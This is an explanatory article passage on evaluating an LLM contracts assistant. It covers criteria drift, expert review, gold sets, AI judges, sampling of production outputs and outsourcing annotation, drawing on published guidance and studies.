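The study was small, sessions lasted about an hour, and most participants worked on a task the researchers had supplied. A contracts lawyer probably has firmer views on notice deadlines than these developers had on hashtags. Her views on how much an answer should explain, or when it should refer the manager to her, are more likely to change. The study was too short to test whether more time would settle the criteria, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it would, because people were adapting the criteria to what the model produced. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read students' work.

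A changed standard is not necessarily a better one. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who assessed chatbot answers over two rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. They paid more attention to references in the second round, but tended to treat having more references as a sign of credibility. The lawyer should therefore write down why she changed a rule.

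Criteria drift, the change in reviewers' standards as they see more outputs, is a good reason to start early. If an expert changes a rule after reviewing 100 drafts, rechecking them at six minutes each takes 10 hours, compared with 300 hours after 3,000 drafts. Starting early lets the team make the largest revisions while there is little to redo, though the criteria will keep changing because a new model will make new kinds of mistakes.

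Drift can also make progress hard to measure. If the lawyer becomes stricter, a better assistant may seem not to have improved. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) corrected for this by having people rate control ideas in both rounds of a study and subtracting the change from their later ratings of AI-written ideas. The old drafts that the team slips back into the lawyer's queue can serve the same purpose. If she passes 24 of 30 the first time and 21 the second, her standard has probably risen by about ten percentage points. A steady 80% pass rate on new drafts would then suggest that the assistant has improved.

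### Where the published advice differs

OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (November 2025) covers many of the same topics for managers. The three sources agree on starting small, using real examples, involving experts and continuing after launch. They differ on who decides and on when to write the criteria.

| | Husain and Shankar | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
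| First batch | 100 varied records, at least 30 read without AI help | 20 to 50 simple tasks, taken from real failures | 50 to 100 outputs from an early version |
| Who decides | Ideally one expert | Two experts should reach the same verdict | Experts, engineers and others share ownership |
| When to write criteria | After reading examples | Early, even before the system can do the task | At the start, then revised after reading outputs |
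| Type of score | Mostly pass or fail | Partial credit for tasks with several parts | Rubrics, without overemphasising superficial points |

Part of the disagreement about timing comes from differences between the products. Anthropic's guidance is about agents, which take actions such as issuing refunds. A developer can specify in advance that the refund should appear in the database, but it is harder to specify what makes an explanation of a renewal clause clear. For the contract assistant, the team could first write down the fixed requirements, such as giving the correct deadline and leaving out details from contracts the manager isn't allowed to see. The lawyer could decide what else matters after reading some answers.

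A team can also share ownership while one person decides. The engineer knows which failures are easy to fix, and the office manager knows which ones waste her time, but the lawyer can have the final say on whether an answer is legally sound.

This guidance rests on the writers' experience and reports no experiments comparing one process with another, though Husain and Shankar's advice on rubrics also draws on Shankar's study of criteria drift. Their figure of 60% to 80% of development time spent on evaluation comes from their own projects and is a poor basis for planning another team's time. Many teams do much less than any of the three recommend. Most of the practitioners in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) had not reached the level of formal evaluation they wanted and relied heavily on human judgement.

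### From notes to guidelines and a gold set

Suppose the lawyer fails 22 of the first 100 answers. The analyst sorts the lawyer's notes and finds that 10 answers missed a renewal clause or got a deadline wrong, 6 used an outdated contract, 4 named a contact who had left the company, and 2 concerned the wrong supplier. A language model can help with the sorting, but the lawyer should check the groups because one labeled "wrong date" might combine misread clauses with subtraction errors, which need different fixes.

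The engineer can fix some groups of failures without further feedback, by removing old contracts from the search system and updating the list of contacts. The team should write guidelines for the remaining failures it can do something about. Each guideline needs a definition, an example that passes, one that fails, and a borderline case with the lawyer's ruling. Pass-or-fail rules are easier to write than scoring rules. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes a tool for AI-assisted scoring, points out that scoring rules have to distinguish each score from the others and still cover every input.

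Databricks' Dolly dataset shows why employees need guidelines too. Its faults were concentrated in certain types of task, but volunteers later repaired under 3% of all entries, so a random check of 100 would have found about three and might have reassured everyone. A worked example might have helped the employee who pasted in text from Wikipedia. If the company asks its other lawyers to write sample answers, it should check each person's first five for each type of task before asking for more.

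The gold set starts with answers the lawyer has already judged. Each case should include the question, the contract and an answer she would accept. The accepted answer also shows that the assistant could have answered correctly. Anthropic advises testing both cases where a behavior should occur and cases where it shouldn't. Its tests for web search in the Claude app included questions that needed a search and questions that didn't, since a model tested only on the first kind might search for everything. The gold set similarly needs contracts that the manager can leave at any time, or the assistant may end up warning everyone about a deadline.

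### A university team that ran short of expert time

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a small team's attempt to do much of this. Between June and August 2025, one of the researchers spent 12 weeks working with three people at a private US university who were building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The researcher recorded about 71 hours of observations and interviewed the developers and the teaching experts who helped them.

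The developers first wanted to record real consultations between the university's teaching experts and its instructors. They dropped this plan because recording would have required consent, might have discouraged instructors from coming, and could have damaged the trust the service depended on. Instead, they staged consultations with four participants. The transcripts needed a lot of cleaning, and people didn't talk the way they would type to a chatbot.

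Next, the team reversed the roles by building a chatbot that played an instructor with a problem. Eighteen paid experts typed their advice to it when they had time. This produced more than 130 dialogues, which the team found useful for evaluation but too few and too similar for fine-tuning, so it generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them for training. The team didn't have time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly and judged only the outputs of the model it trained on them. It could therefore have found a consistent error in the synthetic dialogues only if the error showed up in those outputs.

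The developers drafted evaluation criteria from online advice, found them too generic, and held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts often lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria an AI judge would use. They also couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected the AI judge's scores, so they made only minor edits. One suggested making changes live, and another wanted to read the criteria beforehand.

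The team then asked experts to rate whole conversations using these criteria, but the work was so tedious that the developers took it over. They believed the workshops had taught them how the experts would judge. They also used an AI judge, whose scores could shift when they added to its prompt. At each stage, people or programs with less knowledge of teaching replaced the experts because expert time had run short.

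Fatigue affected the dialogues too. One expert worked for 15 to 20 minutes at a time and could manage only two or three conversations before the problems became repetitive. The expert looked for more interesting cases to stay engaged, which may have left routine questions underrepresented. The expert also thought speaking would be easier than typing.

The experts also worried about what would happen to their knowledge. "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks," one said, after joking that the chatbot was trying to take the expert's job. Most doubted that it could replace them, because instructors often came to them with problems the instructors wanted to keep private. The experts were willing to help partly because colleagues ran the project, and they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts before they start whether the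 team will use their work for training, evaluation or a released product. They also suggest licences that limit later use, and credit or a share of the rights for experts whose contributions have lasting value.

The study followed one team at one university and ended before the chatbot's release, so it can't show whether the substitutions made the chatbot worse. But it shows how easily a plan built around experts can change when each task takes longer than expected. The contracts team could reserve a fixed hour or two of the lawyer's time each week and decide in advance which tasks only the lawyer may do. These should include setting the standard and checking a sample of the training data.

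### Automating the frequent checks

A program can catch some failures without an AI judge. If the company keeps a register of renewal dates and notice periods, code can subtract a ninety-day notice period from a 1 April renewal date and compare the result with the date in the assistant's answer. The team needs only a few examples for each rule, including some that should pass and some that should fail.

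Such checks can be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other problems and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%. A contract check could also reject "January 1st" because the expected answer is "1 January", so someone should read a few of the rejected answers.

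For failures that need judgement, Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples of each type. The team reserves 10% to 20% of them for possible use in the AI judge's prompt and splits the rest into two sets, one for improving the judge and one for a single final test. Where possible, each of these two sets should contain 30 to 50 failures. Finding that many can mean reading far more than 200 answers. If a failure occurs in 10% of answers, the lawyer would have to read about 600 random answers to find 60 failures, which would take 60 hours. Searching for likely failures is quicker, but if the search relies on the same clues as the judge, it will miss the same failures and make the judge look better than it is.

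When the judge disagrees with the lawyer, the error may come from the judge itself, the criteria or the evidence it is given. *RubricCraft* (2026) separates these three sources. A judge given only the assistant's answer can't detect that the contract renews automatically, however good its instructions are. Even a well-tested judge gives a biased count of failures, which the team has to correct using the lawyer's labels.

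The university team tended to treat a criterion as unimportant if most scores on it were perfect, since it didn't help distinguish one model from another. This makes sense for choosing between models but not for catching new faults. Even if the contract assistant has never revealed a confidential contract, the team should still test for that after every update. Anthropic separates difficult tests, which show improvement, from tests that the system should nearly always pass, which show whether an update has broken something.

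### Reading the answers nobody complained about

After launch, complaints can help a team find failures, but they are a poor measure of how many there are. An office manager who receives the wrong notice deadline has no reason to complain until the supplier refuses to end the contract, and she may never connect the problem with the assistant. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?*, advise starting with a random sample. If it contains few problems, the team should write questions designed to make the system break its rules.

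Other ways of choosing answers find different failures. In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) recommend combining a random sample with targeted ones. A team can group similar questions and sample from each group, or look at extreme cases, such as answers that took unusually long. But a long wait may be unrelated to quality, and a small random sample can miss rare failures. OpenAI also recommends automatically sending ambiguous or costly cases to an expert, such as any question about a contract worth more than a set amount.

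*How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) suggests reading at least 100 fresh records in each review cycle, typically two to four weeks long, and 10 to 20 a week in between, mainly unusual ones. The contracts lawyer doesn't have time for all of this. If she read 15 random answers a week, she would have a 54% chance each week of seeing a failure that affects 5% of answers, and a 95% chance over four weeks. That may be enough for a stable assistant. After a change of model, she should read a larger batch at once, because the assistant could otherwise miss notice deadlines for weeks before she saw an example.

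### When to bring in outside workers

Outsourcing the search for failures is usually a mistake, according to *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?*, because the people who see the failures are then not the ones who can fix the product. It makes exceptions for mechanical tasks and tasks that need no knowledge of the product, such as translation. It also accepts hiring outside experts to fill the in-house role, as the company AnkiHub did when it hired fourth-year medical students to judge its system's answers on medical content. For the contracts team, a suitable first task to outsource would be copying renewal dates and notice periods into the register, using ten examples the lawyer has completed.

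*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared internal and external workers at IBM over about a year. The workers created difficult conversations for testing chatbots that answer from documents. For each turn, they asked a question, checked the passages the system had found, searched for better ones and corrected the answer. The seven internal workers could message the researchers and meet them by video. The 40 external workers came from an annotation company, and their questions and feedback went through its representative, who met the researchers weekly. Both groups were professional annotators, so the study compares ways of working together more than levels of expertise.

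The two groups did similar work in a pilot, and both made their conversations too easy. The researchers then gave feedback and improved the instructions and software.

| Average per conversation | Pilot, external | Pilot, internal | Main task, external | Main task, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers corrected | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Searches | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
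| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

In a later review, internal workers accepted 87% of the internal conversations, 69% of the external ones and 72% of a set written by a language model. The model's conversations drew on fewer passages than either group's, and reviewers couldn't add more. The annotation company had rejected 309 of the 800 external conversations before delivery. If the 69% applied to everything it delivered, about 42% of the original external work would have passed both checks, a rate that greatly affects the cost of each usable conversation.

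Much of the difference in the table comes from conversation length. External workers corrected 71% of answers and internal workers 92%, a smaller gap than in the totals. By their own estimates, external workers took 30 to 45 minutes per conversation and internal workers 60 to 75, which is about nine minutes per turn for both groups. Pay may explain the difference in length, because IBM paid internal workers by the hour and external workers only for each accepted conversation.

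The two groups also differed in other ways, so it is hard to credit the closer contact alone. Five of the seven internal workers had at least five years of annotation experience, while 16 of the 24 external workers who answered a survey had less than three. Internal workers also did the reviewing and may have preferred their own group's style. An automatic check had found a problem in 74% of the external conversations they rejected, so most rejections had some basis besides taste. But it had also found a problem in 60% of those they accepted, often after repairs.

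The survey gives better evidence that contact matters. All seven internal workers described the steps of the task in the right order. Three of the ten external workers who had created more than 100 conversations did not, so practice alone had not corrected their misunderstanding. Internal workers had also already raised many of the external workers' problems directly with the researchers.

Rosenthal and colleagues recommend testing the instructions on the internal group first, then having external workers create material and internal workers review and correct it. They also suggest narrow assignments, such as writing an opening question that the chatbot can't answer without asking for clarification. The contracts team could ask outside workers for 50 questions that never name the supplier. One of the lawyer's trained colleagues should check each worker's first few questions within a day or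 two, before a misunderstanding affects the rest.
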